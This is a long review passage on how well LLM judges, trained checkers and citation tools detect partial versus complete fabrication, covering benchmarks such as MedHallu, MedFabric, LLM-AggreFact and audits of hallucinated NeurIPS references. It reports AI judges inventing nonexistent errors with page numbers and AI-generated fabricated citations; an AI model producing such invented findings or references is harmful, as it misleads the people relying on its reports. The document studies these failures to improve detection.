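Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, measured how much written reasoning helps when only one phrase is wrong. A language model paraphrased 26,803 true sentences and then replaced one phrase in each to make a plausible false version. In one pair, a musician's origin changed from Scotland to Ireland. The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

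| Model | Recall, direct | Recall, with reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% | 59.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 78.9% |

Reasoning also made GPT-3.5 flag more true sentences, about 11% instead of 4%, judging by the published precision. But its accuracy rose by 14 points, so the gain did not come only from flagging more sentences.

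The judges had no source text, so the test measured whether they could detect factual errors from memory. Reasoning helped because the model wrote out facts it remembered. GPT-3.5 caught over 80% of the errors about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment. These figures may understate how well a judge can check claims against a source, because the source could supply facts, such as a musician's nationality, that the model would otherwise have to remember.

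The models are also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. But Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in which gpt-6-sol judged responses against its own knowledge. GPT-4o had inserted a single error into some of the responses. The judge's balanced accuracy was 81.6%, even though the prompt asked for no explanation. The two tests used different texts, so their results are only roughly comparable.

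### Asking for a list of errors

A judge can also list all the errors in a text. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, tested this on summaries with human-checked lists of errors. They left out summaries that were almost entirely made up, so the test mainly covers partial fabrication. One summary says Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39, although the source gives Armstrong's age as 38. The summary also dates the Moon landing to the day of the launch.

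The table gives averages over four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Method | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| List the errors directly | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Reason step by step, then list them | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Split the summary into atomic facts and check each | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Give a verdict first, and list errors only if it is "inconsistent" | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with free reasoning achieved the best single result, an F1 of 0.67. Free reasoning also outperformed the fixed procedure of splitting and checking, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that splitting alone adds little.

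Asking a model to list errors can be worthwhile even if the user only wants a yes or no. Peisakhovsky and colleagues got a higher F1 by counting a summary as inconsistent if the model listed at least one error than by asking the yes/no question directly. The direct question led to fewer false alarms but more missed errors. They suggest that having to find every error leads the model to examine the text more thoroughly.

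They also examined 150 of the errors each model missed. The most common kind was a detail that is true but absent from the source. For example, a source reported that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly named the asteroid as Ryugu. To test whether the models missed such details because the details were true, annotators replaced them with false ones of the same kind, such as the wrong British city. The judges caught 88.1% of the false details. Running the judges again on the original errors might have caught a few, but probably far fewer. So a judge told to check whether a summary is faithful to its source partly checks whether the summary is true instead.

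Many false alarms occurred because the models failed to draw an inference that the source allowed. In others, the models flagged omissions, although they were prompted to check only what the summary contained.

### Checking as a reading test

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, give the judge a method that students use for true/false questions in language exams. A model first splits the claim into atomic facts. The judge then asks four questions about each fact, in order:

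1. Does the source mention the subject and the object?
2. Does the source explicitly support how the fact describes them?
3. Does the source explicitly support the relation between them?
4. Can the judge infer anything still unverified from the source?

For claim B, the source mentions the team and the patients, but it does not support the number 420, which nobody could infer from 240. The fourth question allows claims that the source implies but does not state. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the source states that ice can change into water and water into vapour, "and vice versa". The claim that vapour can change into ice passes because it follows from reversing both steps.

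With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 78.0% on a collection of news and dialogue summaries, compared with 75.3% for the best earlier method. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, it reached 76.3%. The questions account for only part of the gain. With splitting but no questions, the scores were 76.5% and 75.9%, and with neither, they were 74.8% and 74.7%.

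The method also used about 90% fewer tokens on the summaries and 82% fewer on LLM-AggreFact than a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering, and it was more accurate by 4.6 and 1.8 points, respectively. Both versions seem to have received the same four questions, so the reduction in tokens comes from switching off the long reasoning. The experiment supports the idea that short, guided reasoning can be enough. The remaining mistakes included rejecting facts over trivial differences in wording.

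### Small models trained for the task

MiniCheck and HalluGuard are small models trained specifically to check claims. MiniCheck was trained on synthetic examples that GPT-4 helped to write, and its largest version has seven billion parameters. HalluGuard (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) has four billion parameters and writes a justification that cites the source.

HalluGuard was trained on claims that a large model wrote, one for each of 86,024 web documents. The document supported half the claims, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added something it didn't support. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model then judged each claim. Where other checks confirmed that the larger model's answer was better, HalluGuard learned to prefer it to the smaller model's.

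The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact. The figures for nimble-v4-max come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which recorded the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026.

| Model | RAGTruth part | All eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| HalluGuard (4 billion) | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| HalluGuard before its training | 83.7% | 73.8% |
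| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1% | 77.2% |
| nimble-v4-max (27 billion) | 90.5% | 79.5% |

HalluGuard ties with MiniCheck on RAGTruth, but training contributed little to that result, because the untrained model was already within 0.3 points. Training helped much more on claims from Wikipedia, where accuracy rose from 68.9% to 80.1%. On CNN and Daily Mail article summaries, which often have just one wrong detail, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.1%.

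Even smaller models can learn to check claims. Ye and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to imitate their 30-billion-parameter judge, then trained it further on cases that only the judge had got right. Its score on LLM-AggreFact rose from 56.3% to 73.6%. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes eight-billion-parameter checkers that also learn to name the type of error.

The top five published systems in November 2026 were all "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Their scores span only one point, so their order means little. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model and scores 79.51%, level with the leader.

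### More errors caught, more false alarms

Hobbs and Hinson also tested the three models in their system separately. The table gives averages over the eleven datasets for a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Judge | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% |
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% |

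On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol showed the same pattern, but GPT-4o-mini, the judge in "The Semantic Illusion", was much more lenient.

The frontier model may have caught more errors because it flags claims more readily, not because it can recognise errors that the decision models can't. All three judges flagged a claim when they estimated its probability of support at below 0.5. Raising that threshold for a decision model would also make it catch more errors and produce more false alarms. If only 50 of 1,000 claims were fabricated, the frontier model would catch about 40 and wrongly flag 193 faithful claims, while decision model A would catch 34 and wrongly flag 100.

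The frontier model had a larger advantage on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Its balanced accuracy on a sample of them was 75.0%, compared with 67.1% and 65.8% for the decision models on the full set. The threshold may also explain part of this gap, since decision model A flagged under 3% of the faithful summaries.

Changing the procedure also helped. The full GauntletScore system, which checks a summary in parts, caught 33 of the 57 faulty summaries, while decision model A caught 21. The system was right about 15 summaries that model A got wrong, in eight cases because it read the summary one sentence at a time and isolated a single wrong detail. This is the most direct evidence here about partial fabrication, but the sample is small, and AI agents rather than people analysed the errors.

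*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared older models on four collections of summaries. GPT-4o with its best prompt averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy, and the largest MiniCheck averaged 73.5%. On FaithBench, whose summaries were chosen because detectors disagreed about them, no judge scored above 68.8%.

They raised this to 84.0% by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the errors. This method works for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but not for a new document, which has no marked summaries.

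### Memory against the source

A judge may reject a faithful claim because the source conflicts with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a wrong one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept any answer that matches the reference.

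Replacing the reference answers to science questions with randomly chosen wrong ones reduced GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. Many of the random replacements were absurd; with plausible ones, GPT-4o's largest drop was 22 points. These tests measured the grading of short answers, which is a different task from checking claims.

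Changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, apparently because it gave the model more room to bring in its own beliefs. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did much better, losing 13.8 points compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Choosing a newer reasoning model therefore seems more effective than rewording the prompt.

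Judges can also make mistakes by relying on the material they are given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the judges had a set of documents and a record of which document had replaced which. When the record had gaps, they still relied on it instead of working out from the documents that one was out of date.

### When most of the claim survives

Judges can make the same mistake as similarity detectors if their instructions direct them to the overall meaning. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines how hearsay can turn into fact in notes that an AI system saves for later use. In one test, the judge missed 14 of 20 notes that a person had labelled misleading. One of its explanations was that the note preserved the "core fact". Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the larger Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but did not remove it. The judge was asked only whether the note would mislead a later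 reader, so it might do better if told to compare how certain the wording is in the note and the source.

Length is again a problem when a judge gives a similarity score. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score the similarity of document pairs from 0 to 100. The documents in each pair were identical except for one sentence, which had an added "not", a different name, or "and" swapped with "or". When the documents had 15 to 19 sentences and the altered sentence was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A threshold of 90 would therefore work very differently for the two judges.

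The position of the altered sentence also affected scores, but by about one point or less for most models. The exceptions were GPT-4o and Gemma 4, which gave scores up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower when the sentence was in the first half of the document. Removing the descriptions of the score bands from the prompt cut Gemma's difference for negations from 6.0 to 0.9 points. Aksoy and colleagues recommend measuring a baseline for each model and prompt. For claim checking, asking whether the source supports every detail is simpler than asking how similar the texts are.

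### Invented findings

A judge that lists errors can make some of them up. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 60 academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The three were a misspelling, a reversed claim (for example, "improvements" became "deteriorations"), and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir".

| Test | Papers | Planted errors found |
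|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 |

In the large batches, the model reported absurd phrases that were in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers and reasons for them. In the first two tests, it found nine of the 12 absurd phrases but only six of the 12 reversed claims, which are closer to real partial fabrications.

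Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but their design makes this doubtful. The model received the 48 papers in six batches of eight, yet it found 15 of the 21 errors in one of the "small" batches, which had seven papers. One extra paper per batch is unlikely to explain the collapse. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open many of them, as the researchers acknowledge.

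The recommended remedies are to use small batches, put the text directly in the prompt, and have a program check that each reported phrase occurs in the document. These make sense under either explanation. The program would have rejected the phrase about a telepathic squirrel, but it cannot find errors that the judge missed, and the judge can quote a phrase accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about it.

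### Leniency towards its own text

Language models can recognise their own writing and tend to rate it too highly. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites evidence that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote a text can also shift its ratings up or down.

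Much of this evidence comes from comparisons of overall quality, so it is less clear how often a judge misses a wrong number because the same model wrote it. Hiding which model wrote the text and using a judge from a different developer are still sensible precautions. Some leaderboards combine judges from several developers, which reduces the influence of any one model's biases.

### Cost and confidence

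In the tests by Liu and colleagues, checking 2,675 RAGTruth responses cost $10.97 with gpt-6-sol and $0.09 with Perplexity's decision model. Each check took about 2 seconds with gpt-6-sol and about 0.3 seconds with Perplexity's model.

People usually save money with a cascade, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to another model. Liu and colleagues built one entirely from decision models. On RAGTruth, Perplexity's model passed its least confident verdicts to a second decision model. This cascade reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for gpt-6-sol, and cost at most about 3% as much. They used the same data to choose how many verdicts to pass on, but choosing on separate data lowered the result by at most half a point.

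gpt-6-sol is a poor choice for the first model in a cascade, because a cascade depends on that model being less confident when it is wrong. Across five kinds of hallucination, it gave 88% of its verdicts a probability of at least 90%, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. A person who reviewed only the verdicts below 90% would miss those mistakes.

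## Is partial fabrication harder to detect than complete fabrication?

Partial fabrication is usually harder to detect, but the size of the gap depends on the method, and few experiments compare the two kinds directly. A simple calculation shows why one would expect a gap. A completely fabricated claim has several wrong details, and a checker needs to notice only one of them. If it notices each wrong detail with probability q, independently of the others, it catches a claim with m wrong details with probability

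1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

With q = 0.6, it catches 60% of claims with one wrong detail, such as claim B, and 99% of claims with five.

In practice, the chances of noticing each error are not independent, because a checker that has the wrong passage may miss all five. A checker can also have less evidence against a complete fabrication. For example, nothing in the article about Dr Osei refutes claim C.

### Omissions, inventions and wrong counts

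The most cited figures for a gap in detection difficulty come from medicine. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 10,000 medical questions with a correct answer and a false one. A language model wrote the false answers, choosing among four kinds of error. A small model, Qwen2 7B, then tried to detect the false answers.

| Kind of error | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | Asked how penicillin treats strep throat, the answer says only that it kills bacteria | 54% |
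| Wrong mechanism | Aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels | 68% |
| Misread question | Asked whether vitamin C helps patients survive sepsis, the answer describes what vitamin C does | 68.8% |
| Invented methods or evidence | "Quantum-guided" knee surgery succeeds 99.7% of the time | 76.6% |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that subtle distortions of real information are harder for models to detect than outright fabrication. The gap between 54% for incomplete answers and 76.6% for invented evidence is weak support for this, because an incomplete answer, such as that penicillin kills bacteria, can be entirely true. Wrong mechanisms are the closest category to partial fabrication, and their detection rate is 68%. Invented evidence makes up only 0.5% of the dataset, or about 50 answers, so the 95% interval around 76.6% runs from roughly 65% to 88%. The true rates for wrong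 mechanisms and invented evidence could therefore be the same.

In another, more relevant experiment in *MedHallu*, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. The groups that fooled language models were closer to the correct answer than the groups that did not, with an average cosine similarity of 0.715 against 0.696. This difference is very small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), so false answers seem to be slightly harder to detect when they are closer to the truth.

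Giving the model the correct passage also narrows the gap in detection between easy and hard errors. Pandit and colleagues called a false answer hard if three language models all chose it over the correct one, and easy if only one did. Without the passage, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.844 on easy items and 0.625 on hard ones. With the passage, the scores were 0.947 and 0.811.

The evidence from AI agents, language models that use tools such as email search, depends heavily on the detector. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software around the model keeps a signed receipt for every tool call, including the number of results. A checker compares the agent's report with the receipts. Basu inserted six types of error into 1,200 reports, 200 of each type. The table shows the share caught for four of the types.

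| Inserted error | Receipts | Trained classifier | Comparing two answers | Pattern rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% | 38% | 20% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% | 45% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% | 30% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% | 48% | 12% |

Receipts make invented tool calls easier to catch than wrong counts, such as reporting five emails instead of three. An invented call has no receipt, but to catch a wrong count, the checker must compare the report with the contents of a real receipt. The other three detectors, however, caught wrong counts more often than invented calls. The receipt system did worst on invented sources, because checking a source can mean fetching a web page, which sometimes fails.

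These figures are also inconsistent. Each of the six types has the same number of cases, and the receipt system's rates for them average 87%, but Basu reports an overall rate of 91%. The gap of less than seven points between invented calls and wrong counts is therefore not strong evidence.

### MedFabric: pairs that differ by about one edit

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, built a benchmark of partial fabrications alone. It has 646 pairs of answers to medical questions, one correct and one false, which usually differ by a single small edit. GPT-4o did most of the work:

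1. It rewrote a correct answer from *MedHallu*, originally by a person, in its own style.
2. Using the supporting passage, it changed one detail to make the answer false.
3. A program checked that the two versions shared most of their wording (a ROUGE-L recall of at least 0.7).
4. GPT-4o judged which version was correct, and only false versions that it wrongly preferred stayed in.

The median ROUGE-L between the two versions is 0.95, although 15% of the published pairs fall below the 0.7 target. In one pair, "with head injuries" becomes "without head injuries", and in another, a heart scan threshold changes from 60 to 50. Three people with biomedical training reviewed 120 pairs. After Kwok and colleagues settled the disputed cases against the full source documents, they confirmed an error in 85.8% of the pairs. Most of the rest were additions that the source neither stated nor contradicted.

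The main experiment varied the passage that the detector received. The table gives macro F1, on which guessing scores about 50% and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3%.

| Passage | GPT-4o | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| Found by a search | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| Wrong | 47.2% | 35.0% |

Kwok and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 91% to 35%, but those two numbers come from different models. GPT-4o fell from 91% to 47% and Qwen3 from 71% to 35%. Both falls are large enough to support the main conclusion that the passage matters a great deal.

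No detector scored much above 60% without a passage to check against. A reasoning model reached 51.6%, and BioMistral, a model trained on medical text, reached 34.3%. These scores mostly measure how well a detector remembers medical facts, because a detector that has never encountered the study cannot tell whether the study's threshold was 50 or 60.

A detector can perform poorly even with access to the correct passage if it uses the passage badly. Kwok and colleagues also built a detector called WEFT, which hides the content words of an answer, has a language model refill the gaps from the correct passage, and compares the two versions. This could expose an error such as an answer that says 420 where the passage says 240. In practice, nearly every refilled gap differed from the original, so a language model had to make the final decision without the passage. WEFT scored 56.7%, about the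 same as a simple prompt with no passage.

The table also shows that GPT-4o performed almost as well with passages found by a simple word-matching search as it did when given the correct passage. The search ranked the right passage first for 93% to 97% of the questions. Adding 997 other medical passages to the collection reduced that range to 87% to 91% and lowered detection scores by only one or two points. A hospital's records would be a harder test, since they contain many similar notes about different patients.

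### Were the detectors misled by the wrong passage?

Kwok and colleagues argue that detectors are misled because they rely on the wrong passage. But Qwen3 may instead be correctly applying a strict rule. A passage unrelated to the question supports neither the correct answer nor the false one, so a strict detector should flag both. Flagging everything gives a macro F1 of 33.3%, close to Qwen3's 35.0%. Separate catch rates and false positive rates would show which explanation is right, since a misled detector would pass false answers and a strict one would flag correct answers.

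The wrong passages were clearly off topic. Their average similarity to the question was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correct passages, on a word-matching measure that gives rare words more weight. Kwok and colleagues use this difference in a simple abstention rule, under which the detector gives no verdict when the similarity is low and the case is left to a person. They tested the rule on an equal mix of correct and wrong passages.

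| Share of answers judged | Macro F1 on those answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 61.0% |
| 76% | 65.7% |
| 60% | 70.7% |
| 50% | 74.2% |

At 50%, nearly all the answers judged (99%) had the correct passage. The rule therefore works by setting aside the half with useless evidence, and it does not improve the verdict on any answer. It would be less effective against the wrong passages that a real search returns. For a question about Dr Osei's trial in Accra, a passage about the same team's trial in Kumasi would pass the rule because it would share most of the important words.

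*MedHallu* tests a different form of abstention by letting the model answer "not sure". With this option, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, but the model gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the questions. Either approach leaves people with many answers to check.

People may not do much better when they have too little source text. Three annotators saw the question, a retrieved snippet and both answers, with the differing words highlighted, and tried to pick the false answer in each of the 120 pairs. Their majority vote had a macro F1 of 53.3%. The abstract calls them expert clinicians, but the paper elsewhere describes them only as biomedically trained and suggests that licensed clinicians would give a better estimate. Kwok and colleagues attribute the low score to snippets that lacked the refuting evidence. If so, the score shows how hard the task is with an inadequate source. GPT-4o's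 89.5% with retrieved passages suggests that the errors are often detectable when the passages contain the answer.

### Edit size and type

Kwok and colleagues examined one detector's verdicts on 545 false answers and found that smaller edits were not harder to catch. The detector caught 73% of answers with one changed token, 66% with two or three, 70% with four to ten, and 60% with more than ten. The correlation between the number of changed tokens and detection was 0.02. But even the larger edits in MedFabric usually leave most of the answer intact, so the result does not extend to claims like claim C.

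The kind of edit mattered more than its size.

| Edit | Share of MedFabric | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Direction ("higher" to "lower") | 2.6% | 82.4% |
| Number | 30.5% | 76.5% |
| Added clause | 2.0% | 66.7% |
| Name or term | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| Negation | 10.7% | 58.8% |

Kwok and colleagues suggest that a number is easy to compare with the passage, whereas a negation leaves all the content words unchanged. This explanation fits the gap between numbers and negations, which is probably too large to be chance. It fits the direction edits less well, because changing "higher" to "lower" also reverses a claim with a single word. But there are fewer than 20 direction edits, so their high rate may not be reliable. The gap between negations and names could also be chance.

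### Why MedFabric cannot settle the question

MedFabric contains no complete fabrications, so it cannot show whether they are easier to detect. Its filter kept only the errors that fooled GPT-4o when the model compared the two answers. This probably makes the benchmark harder than a random collection of one-word errors, especially for GPT-4o.

Models other than GPT-4o also have this difficulty. Kwok and colleagues gave each pair to two Qwen models in both orders and counted a pair as solved only if the model picked the false answer both times. The models solved 37.6% and 41.2% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Testing both orders matters because a judge can be strongly biased toward whichever answer comes first. One small model picked the first answer 97% of the time.

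Scores for the same detectors on both medical benchmarks offer a rough comparison between small edits and broader errors.

| Detector and passage | MedFabric | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct passage | 91.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, no passage | 60.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, correct passage | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, no passage | 57.4% | 59.2% |

With the correct passage, GPT-4o did much better on MedFabric's one-edit errors than on MedHallu's false answers, while Qwen3 did worse. Without a passage, both models did slightly worse on MedFabric. A strong model with the right source may therefore have no particular trouble detecting small errors. But MedHallu does not represent complete fabrication well, because about 76% of its false answers are based on a misreading of the question, and an accurate statement that answers the wrong question may not conflict with the passage.

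Kwok and colleagues also argue that *MedHallu* rewards detectors for recognising writing style. People wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the false ones. A classifier using only features such as sentence length and punctuation separated them with 80.4% balanced accuracy, and one using only words and word pairs reached 88.1%. On MedFabric, where GPT-4o wrote both versions, the same kinds of classifier scored 41.7% and 31.0%.

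A score of 31% is well below guessing, which suggests a cause other than the absence of style cues. The likely reason is that the two answers in a pair are almost identical. If the classifier learns from one of them, it tends to give the other the same label, which is always wrong.

This criticism is serious for any detector trained on *MedHallu*, but it matters less for the comparison between 54% and 76.6%, because that detector was a general-purpose model and a language model wrote all four kinds of false answer. Style may still vary between the four kinds, but the small number of invented-evidence items and the use of omissions are bigger problems.

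### Fabricated references

References allow a clearer comparison of partial and complete fabrication than medical answers do, because a checker can usually compare a reference with the record of the actual paper without interpreting any prose. A title search catches a wholly invented paper but not a real title listed with the wrong authors.

The best-known collection of fabricated citations comes from GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 of them, found in 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these citations into five types.

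| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total invention | 66 | A paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" that does not exist |
| Partial corruption | 27 | A real paper, MuSR, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | A preprint number that leads to a different paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title | 1 | A title that resembles a known researcher's work but matches none of it |

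The boundaries between these types are uncertain. Ansari was the only person who coded the citations. He defines a total invention as having no overlap with any real work, but some citations in that group carry a working preprint number. One of them, for a supposed paper called "Mineclip", also names a real first author. The people who cited it have since told GPTZero that they meant a paper with the same first author. Counting hijacked identifiers as partial would by itself raise the partial share from 27 to 31 percent.

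Ansari also reports that every citation showed more than one type of failure. This is at least partly because the procedure gave each citation both a primary and a secondary type.

### Did the search miss partial corruptions?

GPTZero's method of finding the 100 citations probably undercounts partial corruptions. Its tool flags references that it cannot find online, and a person then decides whether an AI is likely to have invented each one. A reference with a real title is easier to find, so the tool is less likely to flag it. GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated citation also excludes mistakes that a person might plausibly make. For example, Shmatko and colleagues call a reference with a missing author flawed, not hallucinated, but some small AI errors would look the same.

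Shmatko and colleagues say that GPTZero's citation checker catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but an outside test found a much lower rate. For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 2,500 false references, mostly by changing the title, authors or publication details of real ones, and collected 467 more from actual manuscripts. The checker flagged 72% of each set (1,809 and 338). If it caught every complete fabrication at NeurIPS but only 72% of the partial ones, there would have been about 37 partial fabrications, of which it found 27.

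Other audits point in the same direction:

- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count both non-existent works and substantial author mismatches. They estimate that about one in 20 NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two such references. GPTZero listed at least one in about 1% of the papers it scanned. However, GPTZero had a person confirm each case, while the higher estimate covers "likely" hallucinations, so the definition may explain only part of the gap.
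- *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of 50 AI survey papers, found 13 fabricated references. It classed nine as chimeric, meaning that they mix real and false details, and the other four as likely fabricated. Partial mixtures were therefore the majority here but a minority of GPTZero's list. All 13 came from four papers, so the proportions may not be typical.

A stricter search would also flag mistakes made by people. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, examined 225 references whose titles led to real papers but whose authors looked wrong, along with 904 that it could not match automatically. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no matching publication and some of the details were verifiably false. A reference to a real paper with the wrong authors may not meet that standard, because a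 search can find the paper. Even when a checker finds a partial error, it may be impossible to tell whether an AI or a person introduced it. That makes it harder to estimate how often AI fabricates references, though the reference needs correcting either way.

### Comparing one field at a time

A tool that compares several fields should catch partial corruptions that a title search misses. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested one on GPTZero's 100 citations. A language model extracts the title, authors and journal, and the tool finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic work. It scores each field from 0 to 100 and combines them:

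score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal.

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the tool cannot extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title score instead.

The tool labelled 66 citations as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. It flagged 94 of the 100 if "partial" counts as a warning, and 66 if it does not. The first two counts nearly match Ansari's 66 and 27, but Neralla and colleagues do not claim that the same citations fall in the same groups.

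Mismatched author names exposed most of the fakes. Among the citations labelled partial, the average title score was 93.6, while the average author score was 8.1. All six citations that passed had title scores above 92. The fabrications that passed in this test closely resembled real papers, which is some of the clearest evidence that partial fabrication is harder to detect.

Some of the difficulty comes from the scoring formula. Suppose a reference has a real title, completely wrong authors and no journal. Its score is 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, which is "partial". If one of five listed authors is right, the score rises to 60 + 5 + 15 = 80, which is "verified". Leaving out real authors doesn't lower the score, because the author score is the share of listed names that belong to the paper. The MuSR citation lists four authors, three of them correct, so it would get an author score of 75 even though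 it omits two real authors. One of the six citations that passed has that same author score.

Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight or letting a clear author mismatch override a matching title. Shi and colleagues require every field to agree, with some tolerance for name formats and for papers that first appeared as preprints. This is strike-out scoring, which risks more false alarms. The NeurIPS test could not measure this risk because it included no genuine references.

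A benchmark with separate labels for partial and complete fabrication would help answer this question. Misra and Udandarao (2026) propose one in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)*, with three classes: valid, partially valid and hallucinated. Their method combines a database search, approximate text matching and a language model. They report early improvements over exact matching but no separate results for each class, so the work does not yet show which class is harder to detect.

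### References that the largest audits leave out

The largest audits mostly measure complete fabrication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in several databases and calculated how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. From this increase, they estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across four collections of papers. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, so the estimate excludes it. The estimate can also miss an invented title if several papers have already cited it.

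The estimate still includes many references that mix real and false details. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in hallucinated references were only 22% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's profile. A reference with an invented title can therefore credit a real person. Such a reference is a complete fabrication when judged by whether the paper exists, but a partial one when each field is judged separately.

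A different audit, published in *The Lancet*, starts from identifiers instead of titles. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the method looks up each identifier and compares the details of the paper it finds with those in the reference. This can expose a hijacked identifier, which would be missed by only checking whether the link works.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) ranks fabricated references by how hard they are to detect. References that mix real and fabricated details are in the middle, because a checker must compare several fields. The hardest cases are real papers, cited with correct details, that do not say what the citing author claims. If a student correctly cited the article about Dr Osei for the false claim that the team enrolled 420 patients, every reference checker would pass the citation, and only a comparison with the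 article's text would find the error.

### How the answer changes with the method

The evidence is strongest for simple methods and weakest for language models that have the right source.

| Method | Which is harder to catch? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Partial, by a wide margin | Good. Sinha's detector separated swapped answers perfectly but flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval, though the datasets also differ in format |
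| NLI that flags only contradictions | Complete | Follows from the labels, since an unrelated claim is usually neutral |
| Checking triples | Perhaps partial | Weak. Osmanaj's small gap could be chance, and the test had no complete fabrications |
| Language model with the right passage | Unclear | Weak. The two medical benchmarks give opposite answers for two models |
| Receipts for tool calls | Depends on the error | Weak. The errors are artificial and the published rates do not add up |
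| Title search for references | Partial | Very good. A real title passes whatever the other details are |
| Comparing fields of references | Partial | Moderate. All six misses resembled real papers, but the test had no genuine references |

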